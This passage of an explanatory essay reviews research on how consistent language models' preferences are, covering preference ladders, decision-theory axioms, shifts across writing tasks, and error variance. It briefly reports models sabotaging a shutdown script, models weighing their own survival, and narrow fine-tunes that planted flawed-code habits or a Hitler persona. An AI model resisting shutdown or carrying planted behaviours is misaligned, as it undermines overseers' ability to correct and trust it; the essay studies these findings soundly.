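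The three researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, to form a seven-step ladder. In the ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes", the lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is a happiness more intense than any the person has known. The researchers kept 100 ladders after checking them.

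They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements that appeared in no ladder, 20 times per pair, with ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between steps of the happiness ladder and saving an alligator from death, it chose step 4 less often than step 3, and step 7 less often than step 6, so the curve failed.

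The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two. On average, 59.5% of curves passed, with rates ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves passed.

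### How much a failed curve means

These pass rates are far above chance. Seven different win rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 tries on average. Ties make passing easier, but if each win rate were 0%, 50% or 100% at random, only 36 of the 2,187 possible curves (1.6%) would pass. The models clearly respond to the ladders, and a simple formula based on a step's position predicted their held-out choices well.

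However, a small dip counts as much as a large one. Suppose a model picks step 4 over the alligator 90% of the time and step 5 only 80% of the time. It still prefers both to the alligator, so it has no cycle, but the curve fails. Random variation is probably not the main cause of dips, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Twenty repeats therefore give little more information than one answer in each order, and a dip usually means that the model's answer changed in at least one order.

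The wording may have caused the model to change its preference. Step 4 of each ladder is the original outcome, often a short, plain sentence, and Opus 4.6 wrote the longer steps around it. The top step of the happiness ladder mentions tears as well as laughter. In one check, the researchers had GPT-5.5 look for steps that changed something besides the intended property. Only 9 of the original 146 ladders passed outright. The researchers dropped 22 that clearly failed and kept inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive on this check. Some dips may be reasonable responses to unintended differences between steps.

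The test is also too easy in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A model gets a perfect curve if it picks the alligator over every step from the faintest contentment to the greatest joy, or if its choices don't depend on the ladder at all. Opus 4.6, the top scorer with reasoning on, had notably flat curves on average. A statistical test for an upward trend found one in only 58.0% of its curves, the lowest share of any configuration. Since 80.1% of its curves passed, at least 22% of all its curves passed without a detectable rise. Some of these may reflect firm priorities, such as always putting an animal's life above ten minutes of pleasure. Others may reflect choices that don't depend on how much is at stake, which would be poor evidence of stable values.

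Inconsistency was greatest in contested subjects. Without reasoning, an average of 38% of curves passed on personal freedom and 40% on religion, compared with 68% on saving lives and species. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but religion had only one ladder and personal freedom three. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted choices better on religion, at 98.6%, than on the other three subjects. Both results may be right, because that paper used a fixed list of outcomes and the ladder test used graded versions. A model could have a settled ranking of statements about religion and still respond erratically when someone strengthens one of them.

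### Size and capability

Within the GPT-5.4 family, consistency did not rise steadily with size. Without reasoning, 25.3% of curves passed for Nano (the smallest model), 54.1% for Mini, and 41.3% for the standard model. Mini also had the highest pass rate when all three used reasoning. Two much smaller models from other companies, Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 58.2% and 60.0% without reasoning, about the same as standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

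The researchers conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes small models more consistent. The small model may pick up the larger one's most typical responses and lose some of its variety. This might explain why Mini beat the standard model, but not why Nano scored low.

These results need not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who tested a much wider range of ability. Some of their models were so weak that they probably misread many of the questions, and a model that misreads an option will choose inconsistently whatever its values are. Every model in the ladder test could already order the steps with over 90% accuracy, except one that the researchers didn't score on this. Once a model understands its options, more capability may do little to make its choices more consistent.

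Other recent measurements fit this explanation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on six consistency conditions in financial choices. On transitivity, Qwen 3 8B already scored 0.957 out of 1, and Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models were only slightly higher, at 1.000. The models did worst on a condition that requires the preference between two options to stay the same when a third becomes available, which is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Qwen3.5 9B was about as predictable as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, at 93.6% and 93.4%.

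Training that turns a base model into an assistant may matter more than size. For the base version of GLM-4.5, 10.1% of curves passed, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. The researchers think this supports the idea that a base model contains many possible characters and later training selects among them. If that is right, an assistant is consistent mostly because developers trained it to play one character, and it doesn't need to discover and repair conflicts among its values.

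The comparison is flawed, though. The researchers read the base model's preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer. These almost never tie, so the base model couldn't benefit from flat curves as the others did. The researchers also attribute its low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but that is hard to reconcile with their test for a rising trend, which was positive in 87.4% of its curves.

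In these studies, capability has a limited effect on consolidation. It removes elementary contradictions, probably because a more capable model understands the options better, but the studies give no reason to think that it also reduces the number of values behind the choices. They provide little evidence about the pressure that comes from training on long tasks, because forced choices between unrelated sentences involve no work that inconsistent choices could waste.

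### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning had a larger effect than size in the GPT-5.4 family. The table gives the share of curves that passed, and the share with a detectable upward trend, for the six models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
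| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Nano with reasoning beat the standard model without it. Outside OpenAI's family, however, reasoning raised two models' scores by 4.1 and 2.1 points and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's by 8.8. It also made upward trends rarer in all six models. Reasoning may therefore have raised some scores by making models more decisive, since a model that chooses the same side at every step produces a flat curve, which passes. But with reasoning on, the position of a step also better predicted the held-out choices of all three GPT-5.4 models, so decisiveness can't be the whole explanation.

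The gains were also uneven across subjects. For standard GPT-5.4, the pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on lives and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The researchers argue that if reasoning created consistent values, it would help most where consistency was lowest, so they conclude that it brings out preferences a model already has. Across models, however, the same argument supports the opposite conclusion, because Nano was the least consistent and gained the most. Nano may have had fairly settled preferences that it could not apply without working through the question, but the data are also consistent with it forming preferences on the spot.

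In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, mostly small open ones, comply better with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they reason. They found that compliance was higher with reasoning across model families. To test completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders and counted any change of answer as a violation. To test transitivity, they asked about triples of options, including moral ones such as telling a lie to save a life.

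Their tests of continuity and independence are less informative about values, because the prompts told the model to maximise its money. In one test, the model chose between 20 dollars for certain and a gamble that paid 30 dollars with probability p and 10 dollars otherwise, while the researchers raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of 5. A model that follows the instruction should switch to the gamble once, at 50%, where the gamble is worth

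0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20

Reasoning helps with this arithmetic. Passing shows that a model can pursue an assigned goal, whatever its own preferences are like.

Other questions in the study gave no such instruction, and the reasoning models still tended to choose the option with the higher expected payout. Without reasoning, models often chose almost regardless of the odds. This is the best evidence in these studies that reasoning moves a model towards expected utility maximisation, but the questions involved small sums of money, where multiplying probabilities by prizes is the textbook method, so the models may have recognised the kind of exercise. In one published example, a small Qwen model had to choose between 20 dollars and 30 dollars. Its reasoning raised the possibility that the user was testing it and concluded that an AI has no preferences and should answer "Indifferent", but the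 model then chose the 30 dollars.

A prompt could also change a model's preferences while only slightly reducing its compliance with the axioms. When Tak and colleagues told models to imagine that they were afraid, compliance fell modestly, but some models almost stopped gambling, even when the odds were good. An agent can satisfy the axioms whether it avoids or accepts risk, so a high compliance score does not mean that a model has the same utility function under every prompt.

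The study also found that the models priced objects in a way a trader could exploit. The researchers asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an object it owned, such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for one. People usually ask more than they would pay, but every model asked less on average across the objects. When the researchers tried to remove the effect by telling one reasoning model that the object was a gift and that someone else wanted to buy it, its asking price rose but stayed below what it would pay.

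A model that sold a mug for 8 dollars and bought it back for 10 would lose 2 dollars each time. Nobody tested models on this kind of repeated trade, known as a money pump, and a model that saw both prices together might correct one of them. Tak and colleagues suggest that the low asking prices may come from a habit of being fair to buyers, a value that applies when the model is selling. The researchers asked for the two prices in separate prompts, so the model could not see that they conflicted, however long it reasoned about one of them.

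## The same choices made inside different tasks

The models answered the questions about mugs, parrots and happiness ladders outside any task. People usually ask models to write or do something, and if a model's values are a patchwork, its choices should change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested this by having five models make the same choices as part of different writing tasks, for a total of more than 1.2 million choices.

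### One question in five settings

In the first experiment, the models compared countries. A typical prompt gave the model a vlog script to write, two countries to compare, and a question such as which has better vibes. The model had to write the script and choose a country. Other versions replaced the script with a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, and a neutral version had the question but no writing task. No prompt gave the model a character to play. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or word-fragments) before naming its choice, and ties were not allowed.

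Fifteen countries make 105 pairs. Four of the six questions were matters of taste (vibes, beauty, coolness and interesting culture), and two had a factual basis (democracy and life expectancy). The researchers asked each question 20 times with the countries in each order, so each model made

105 × 6 × 5 × 40 = 126,000 choices

To compare two settings, they counted how often each country in a pair was chosen, then combined the 105 pairs in one statistical test. They used only the choices that stayed the same when the countries swapped places, about 80% of the total. The choices differed significantly between settings in 37% of the 300 comparisons (five models, six questions and ten pairs of settings). If the setting made no difference, about 5% would differ significantly by chance.

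A combined test like this can miss a reshuffle because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. In a separate test, a country's rank differed significantly between at least two settings for 76.7% of country-question combinations. This measure is lenient, since each combination had ten chances to differ.

Any change of wording might alter some choices, so the researchers repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the same settings described in different words, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. Rewording changed the choices significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons, while changing the setting did so in 22 of 60 for the same model. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce. Rewording also moved countries only about a third as far up or down the rankings as changing the setting did.

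On matters of taste, all five models shifted towards countries of the Global South in vlog scripts and towards those of the Global North in neutral prompts, compared with each model's own average. A bare question is therefore one setting among others. Mazeika and colleagues asked bare questions, so their results may apply only to that setting.

### What one trade-off looks like in two settings

The second experiment used 50 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, including sums of money, lives saved in seven regions, animals saved, world events and gains in power for AI systems. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to each model's choices as the earlier study did, but separately for each setting.

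The broad order of outcomes was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order. Nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom throughout. The order among similar outcomes was less stable, especially for human lives, animals and the AI's own survival. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself with preventing one death in each of seven regions. It ranked stopping the AI system higher for six regions when it wrote a school essay, for two in a vlog script and for none in the other settings.

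The researchers also calculated exchange rates, each the utility of one outcome divided by the utility of another. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest rate across the five settings by the smallest. The median ratio was 2.47.

Suppose a model values saving 100 elephants twice as much as saving 100 dogs when it writes a school essay. If this rate shifts by the median factor, the model may value the elephants 2 × 2.47 = 4.94 times as much when it writes a Reddit post. A charity asks it to choose between one elephant project and three dog projects, each of which saves 100 animals. If the projects' values add up, the model recommends the dogs in the essay, by 3 to 2, and the elephants in the post, by 4.94 to 3. An agent that acted on both rates could also lose by trading back and forth, like the agent whose rate between dog walks and diamonds differed at work and at home.

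The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five settings. The typical factor between two settings was 1.55. The exchange rate between money and a human life shifted by a median factor of 1.89 across all five. Exchange rates are also sensitive to small errors when an outcome hardly matters, because the researchers gave "no change" a utility of 0, and dividing by a number near 0 magnifies them. They tested rewording and temperature only on the country questions, so there is no baseline for how much an exchange rate moves when the setting stays the same.

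### Whether sensitivity rises with capability

The country experiment suggests that more capable models make less uniform choices across tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if capability consolidated values. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, changed its choices significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33. Trhlik and colleagues write that sensitivity to context "appears to track capability".

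| Model | Country comparisons that differed (of 60) | Of these, on matters of taste (of 40) | Average move of an outcome, in places out of 50 | Moves that were significant | Median exchange-rate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 10 | 2.7 | 12% | 1.69 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 14 | 2.9 | 18% | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 20 | 3.0 | 29% | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17 | 1.5 | 17% | 2.15 |
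| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 | 2.6 | 33% | 3.68 |

Five models from four developers can't establish a trend. Even if capability had nothing to do with sensitivity, the weakest model would be lowest and the strongest highest by luck one time in 20 (1/5 × 1/4). The other three are almost level in the first column. The five also differ in their training data, release dates and developers' methods, any of which might explain the gap. Only the two Llama models share a developer, and the two measures give opposite results for them. The larger model changed more of its country choices, but its outcomes moved only about half as far as the smaller one's.

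Steadier answers also make differences more likely to be significant. Llama 3.1 8B's outcomes moved about as far between settings as Claude's (2.7 places against 2.6), but only 12% of its moves were significant, compared with 33% of Claude's. The smaller model probably answers more erratically, which makes a real shift harder to tell from noise. In a further run, Llama 3.3 70B had to answer the country questions without writing anything first. Its answers became steadier, and the number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41, even though the setting now moved the balance between North and South by less. If more capable models answer more steadily, as Mazeika and colleagues found, the number of significant differences will rise with capability even if the models' values don't depend more on context.

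Claude's lead in the country experiment comes from the two factual questions, which account for 14 of its 33 significant comparisons. Qwen3 30B is slightly ahead on matters of taste. Claude's choices about life expectancy were almost perfectly regular in 104 of the 105 pairs of countries. The exception was Saudi Arabia against the United States, which may explain most of the six significant comparisons on this question.

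The best evidence for the trend is in the exchange rates, where Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest median shift and Claude the highest. But the order changes at the 75th percentile, where the shift was a factor of 3.09 for Llama 3.3 70B, 5.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, 7.74 for Claude and 10.90 for Mistral Small 4. These five models therefore give no sign that capability makes choices more uniform across tasks, but they don't show that it makes them less uniform.

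### Separate values, different readers, or an imagined author

Even a large, well-measured shift would not prove that a model has a patchwork of values. The model might have one, with a vlog script activating values that an essay does not, as shard theory would predict. Trhlik and colleagues favour a similar view, suggesting that each setting draws on different values that the model absorbed from its pretraining text.

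A model whose one value is giving users what they need could also produce these shifts. The prompts asked for the choice as part of a piece of writing. A teacher wants a case that the student can defend with evidence, while a vlog's viewers want somewhere that looks fun. Recommending Kenya to a teacher and recommending it to viewers are then different outcomes, just as wearing shoes at work differs from wearing them at home, so the model isn't being inconsistent. A more capable model might shift more because it is better at judging what each reader wants. This explanation fits questions about vibes well but fits questions about life expectancy poorly, since every reader needs the same answer to those. It also doesn't easily explain shifts in the price of a human life.

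Third, the model may write what the author of such a text would probably think. The "I" in a vlog script is the person who will read it to the camera, and the models saw a great many Reddit posts in pretraining. This would explain why all five leaned the same way in vlog scripts, since they learned about vloggers from much the same text. It would also explain why Claude, oddly, rated owing money and a crash in American house prices more favourably in Reddit posts than elsewhere. Some Reddit users might welcome cheaper houses, whereas it is hard to see how a reader's needs could make a debt better.

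Qwen3 30B's median exchange-rate factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when it answered immediately instead of writing first. Most of the shift therefore seems to arise while the model writes in the style of the setting. This fits the model imagining an author or reader better than it fits the opening line directly activating a value. But the setting still made a difference when the model answered immediately, and writing might give an activated value more time to influence the choice.

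The best explanation of the Reddit and vlog results seems to be that the model writes as an imagined author, in which case the results don't measure its own values. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. They reply that their warning holds whatever the cause. That is right for safety testing, because it doesn't matter to the reader of harmful advice whose opinion the advice represents. But the cause matters a great deal to the question of consolidation, because a model that expresses different values when writing as different authors may still have settled values of its own.

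An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | If each task activates separate values | If one value serves different readers | If the model speaks for an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task and reader, but the prompt describes a different author | Choices stay much the same | Choices stay much the same | Choices follow the author |
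| Same task and author, but a different reader | Choices stay much the same | Choices follow the reader | Choices stay much the same |
| While writing, the model must also divide a real grant in its own name, and no reader will see how | Choices still depend on the task | Choices no longer depend on the task | Choices no longer depend on the task |

The grant is the most informative change, because describing the author or the reader could itself activate a value. Suppose the model gives most of the money to elephants while working on a Reddit post, and most of it to dogs while working on an essay. Neither the readers nor the imagined author would explain the difference, since the same animals live or die in both cases. The test also requires the model to believe that the grant is real.

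### Ratings, choices and free answers

Changing how a model answers can alter its apparent values as much as changing the task. Researchers often distinguish stated preferences, the values a model endorses in the abstract, from revealed preferences, which they infer from its choices in particular situations. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 24 models. It measured stated preferences by asking which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and revealed preferences by giving the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values. Each method ranked the same 16 values.

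Agreement between the rankings depended heavily on the answers the researchers allowed. When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement varied widely. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers discarded those answers, agreement rose. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below, because many models rarely chose a side.

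If capability consolidates values, more capable models should show closer agreement. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on the 16 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation between capability and agreement was −0.20 when models always had to pick a side, 0.58 when they could abstain only on the abstract questions, and −0.04 when they could always abstain. Only the 0.58 correlation was significant (p = 0.02). If there were no real effect, at least one of three independent tests would reach p = 0.02 or lower about 6% of the time. If allowing abstention only on the abstract questions is the right method, more capable models do act more in line with the values they firmly endorse, but the evidence comes from only 16 models.

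Discarding "depends" answers may also remove evidence of a patchwork of values. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers to the abstract questions were neutral. An assistant that puts privacy first with medical records and truthfulness first with news reports should answer "depends" when someone asks which matters more. So should an assistant with a single goal that both values serve, and an assistant with a gap in its preferences might too.

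The researchers also gave each model its own stated ranking before presenting the dilemmas. This brought a few models' choices closer to the ranking but moved others further away, including those of all the Claude models. The result is weak evidence about reflection because the researchers didn't ask the models to examine the ranking or resolve its conflicts with their choices.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on the same material. They tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations, most of which were moral or practical dilemmas. The models rated responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own answers. The researchers summarised the results of each method as a ranking of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security and benevolence.

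Among the 17 configurations with complete results, the median correlation was 0.73 between value rankings from ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Ratings reliably predicted later choices in 10 of the 17. GLM-4.7's top values were stimulation and benevolence in ratings, self-direction and benevolence in choices, and security and achievement in free answers, so an average of the three rankings would not describe any of them.

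Part of this disagreement comes from the measuring tools. The researchers used other language models to identify the values in free answers. One found no value in almost half the answers, while the others found at least one in about 97%. No configuration met the team's standard for claiming that ratings and free answers express the same values, mainly because too many answers yielded no usable score. The low correlations therefore don't show that the values differ. *GYROval* (2026) points out that the study also left out proprietary frontier models because it needed access to the models' internals, so it can't test whether the most capable systems are more consistent.

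Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, suggest why answers about values might be more orderly than behaviour. They gave eight open models two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's values. They also calculated how likely each model was to give various replies to real requests for help or advice, and used a survey of 681 people to link those replies to values. The two questionnaires ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlation with the replies was only about 0.3. It is fairly obvious what questionnaire items measure, so a model can recognise an item about helping others and give the approved answer each time. A model's replies linked to the same value were no more consistent with each other than randomly grouped replies.

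That last result may be weaker evidence against unified values than it looks, because the groups of replies came from people. Two replies belonged to the same value if people who held that value tended to find both similar to their own thinking. A model could have a few consistent values of its own that don't match these groups. The probability of a reply also depends on its wording, and that effect may hide a weaker preference for what the reply recommends.

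Chetvergov and colleagues found one regularity that doesn't depend on a list of values. After a model had written its own answer to a dilemma, they asked it to choose between that answer and the prepared ones, presenting each pair in both orders. They scored a comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prepared answer both times, and 0 if it switched. All 17 configurations that met their criteria preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. A model may rate one response highest and then write something different, but it will usually choose what it wrote when given both. This could reflect a settled view about the dilemma, or only a preference for text that resembles its own.

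## Whether more capable models fail in more consistent ways

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses each word partly at random. If capability unifies a system's values around a single goal that its developers didn't want, its mistakes should become more alike, since they would all serve that goal. Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that models' mistakes don't reliably become more alike as the models improve.

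The idea goes back to a survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. Volunteers listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. Among living things, AI models and institutions, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

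The survey collected opinions, and the raters agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. Their instructions combined how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour with how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* pointed out that these can differ. Someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment undermines himself, but someone with many unrelated aims may pursue them all efficiently. A thermostat seems coherent in the first sense mainly because it can do only one thing.

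### Bias, variance and a worked score

The 2026 experiments used a calculation instead of the raters' opinions. The team put each question to a model at least 30 times and used the answers to calculate error-incoherence, which is variance divided by total error (squared bias plus variance).

The Brier score, which adds up squared distances from the right answer, gives the simplest example. Suppose a question has two options and A is right. Choosing A counts as (1, 0) and choosing B as (0, 1). A model that always chooses B has an average answer of (0, 1), so

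bias² = (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2

Its variance is 0, because its attempts never differ, and its error-incoherence is 0/2 = 0. A model that chooses A half the time and B the other half has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5), so

bias² = (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.5

Each attempt also lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from that average, so the variance is 0.5 and the error-incoherence is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

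If a model is right with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, its score works out as

2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p

A model that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9. In this simple case, the score is the chance that the model, after making a mistake, would get the same question right on another attempt. A high score means that trying again often helps, not that the model makes many mistakes.

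The team tested models on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general academic subjects. It also used SWE-bench, where models fix reported faults in real software, and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On SWE-bench, the score depends on which automatic tests the repaired software passes. A model that always fails the same one of four tests scores 0, while one that fails a single test per attempt, each equally often, scores 0.75. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all available in mid-2025.

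### What the team found

The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal-sized groups. On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher for questions with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. The increase was almost the same for every size of Qwen3 model, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. In one of the most variable examples, Sonnet 4 made 30 attempts at a safety question about being disconnected and changed its answer on almost every one.

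The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose slightly, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Larger models had less bias and variance in every group, but on hard questions variance shrank more slowly than bias. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise in error-incoherence on the hardest questions.

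The team also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small network that gets stuck halfway has a large bias even though it isn't pursuing a different goal.

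Two methods made mistakes more consistent. Letting a model reason longer, through a setting developers provide, slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more. The team had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that is right half the time, averaging groups of four would cut variance from 0.5 to 0.125 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.125/0.625 = 0.2.

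Averaging doesn't change what the model values, so its mistakes can become more consistent without its values becoming more unified. An agent can rarely use averaging, because it can't undo its actions and start again 32 times. Small variations therefore tend to add up over a long task unless the agent notices and corrects them.

### Whether difficulty explains the link with reasoning

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might cause both the long reasoning and the scattered mistakes. To control for this, the team compared attempts at the same question. It split the attempts at each GPQA question by whether they used more or less reasoning than the median, and did the same on SWE-bench with the number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This difference in incoherence was also much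 larger than the improvement from raising the reasoning limit.

Another critic replied that this comparison doesn't remove every effect of the question. Some wrong answers are easy to justify in a few lines, while others need a long argument. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question with four options, whether it reasons briefly or at length. When it reasons briefly, its only tempting mistake is B. When it reasons at length, it can also talk itself into C or D. By the Brier score, the two halves would differ:

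| | A (right) | B | C | D | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempts | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Long attempts | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.73 |

The team found that longer attempts are no less accurate, but their mistakes are more varied. This may be because the question makes many wrong answers plausible, not because the model tends to lose track of its reasoning. Causation could also run the other way, if a model that is already unsure reasons for longer.

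The cause of varied mistakes may not matter much for predicting how systems will fail at long projects. A month's work on a shop's accounts offers many more plausible ways to go wrong than an exam question does, so mistakes would probably vary whatever the cause. The cause matters more for judging whether a system's values have unified into coherent goals, because a question with many tempting wrong answers would produce mistakes as varied in a system with one goal as in a system with twenty.

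### Why the score can rise while answers become steadier

The result about model size has a different weakness. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-analysed the original team's data and found that its main formula gives odd results when each answer is a single letter. The formula uses logarithms instead of squares, which makes the penalty for a confident wrong answer very large. If a model's most common answer is right, its bias almost disappears and nearly all its error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that guesses evenly among three options scores 0.940.

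Graham and colleagues show that over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of attempts that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of attempts that are wrong. Suppose a small model and a large one each answer ten questions ten times:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets right | 0 | 4 |
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 5 | 1 |
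| Questions it usually gets right | 5, with 4 slips each | 5, with 2 slips each |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Departures from its usual answer | 20 | 10 |
| Approximate error-incoherence | 20/70 = 0.29 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small model, but its score is much higher because it avoids most of the mistakes the small model makes every time.

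Graham and colleagues then calculated four other measures: the spread of a model's answers, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the model's usual answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

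These results don't contradict the original ones. The original study examined what kind of mistakes remain, however few there are, and in the example a larger share of the large model's mistakes comes from variation. But calling the large model "more incoherent" is misleading, because it changes its answer less often. The formula also can't explain all of the study's findings, because on easy questions the score fell as models grew, even though the larger models were more accurate.

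The formula's quirk doesn't obviously undermine the finding about reasoning length. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, so the quirk would tend to lower the score on those questions, but the score rose. The team's summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the link between long tasks and variable errors the most robust finding, which seems right.

### Asking newer models the same question twenty times

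The models in the original study are now more than a year old. Graham and colleagues tested newer ones, but looked for contradictions instead of errors. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 questions, 20 times each. One of the 16, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted each set of 20 answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time.

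Graham and colleagues used short questions with a clear answer or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, to exclude two causes of variation that would affect even a perfectly coherent agent. The first is ambiguity. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task, but this behaviour largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The second is indifference. A model that has to choose between saving people from two countries may pick one almost arbitrarily, and when researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

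The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. On average they held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means that all 20 answers agree and 2 means that they split evenly between two positions. All 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that current models have steady answers to questions like these, but Graham and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. The answers they treat as clear-cut are often the ones developers train models to give, which favours the finished products of large companies. The models also answered in a single turn, without tools, and mostly with reasoning switched off, so the test doesn't cover the long tasks on which the original team found the most variation.

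The same test gave very different results for models that had received narrow extra training. GPT-4.1 described itself in the same way all 20 times. A version trained to write code with hidden security flaws gave five incompatible accounts of who it was across attempts. Another version was trained on harmless-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that it adopted his persona, but Graham and colleagues found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?"

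In these models, a small amount of training weakened a consistent character without replacing it with another. Adding an equal amount of ordinary data prevented the effect in the two versions where the researchers tried this, both trained on politically slanted economics. This kind of consistency therefore seems to depend on how broad a model's training is, and further training can reduce it. The evidence is less clear for the most inconsistent versions, because they also became worse at school mathematics. The version trained on flawed code fell from 94% to 78% on a standard test, so its contradictions may partly reflect lost ability.

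### What variable mistakes imply about values

A single goal and a patchwork can each produce either kind of mistake. Take the poet who plans to leave his job and live off his poems, and suppose that the right reply is an honest warning:

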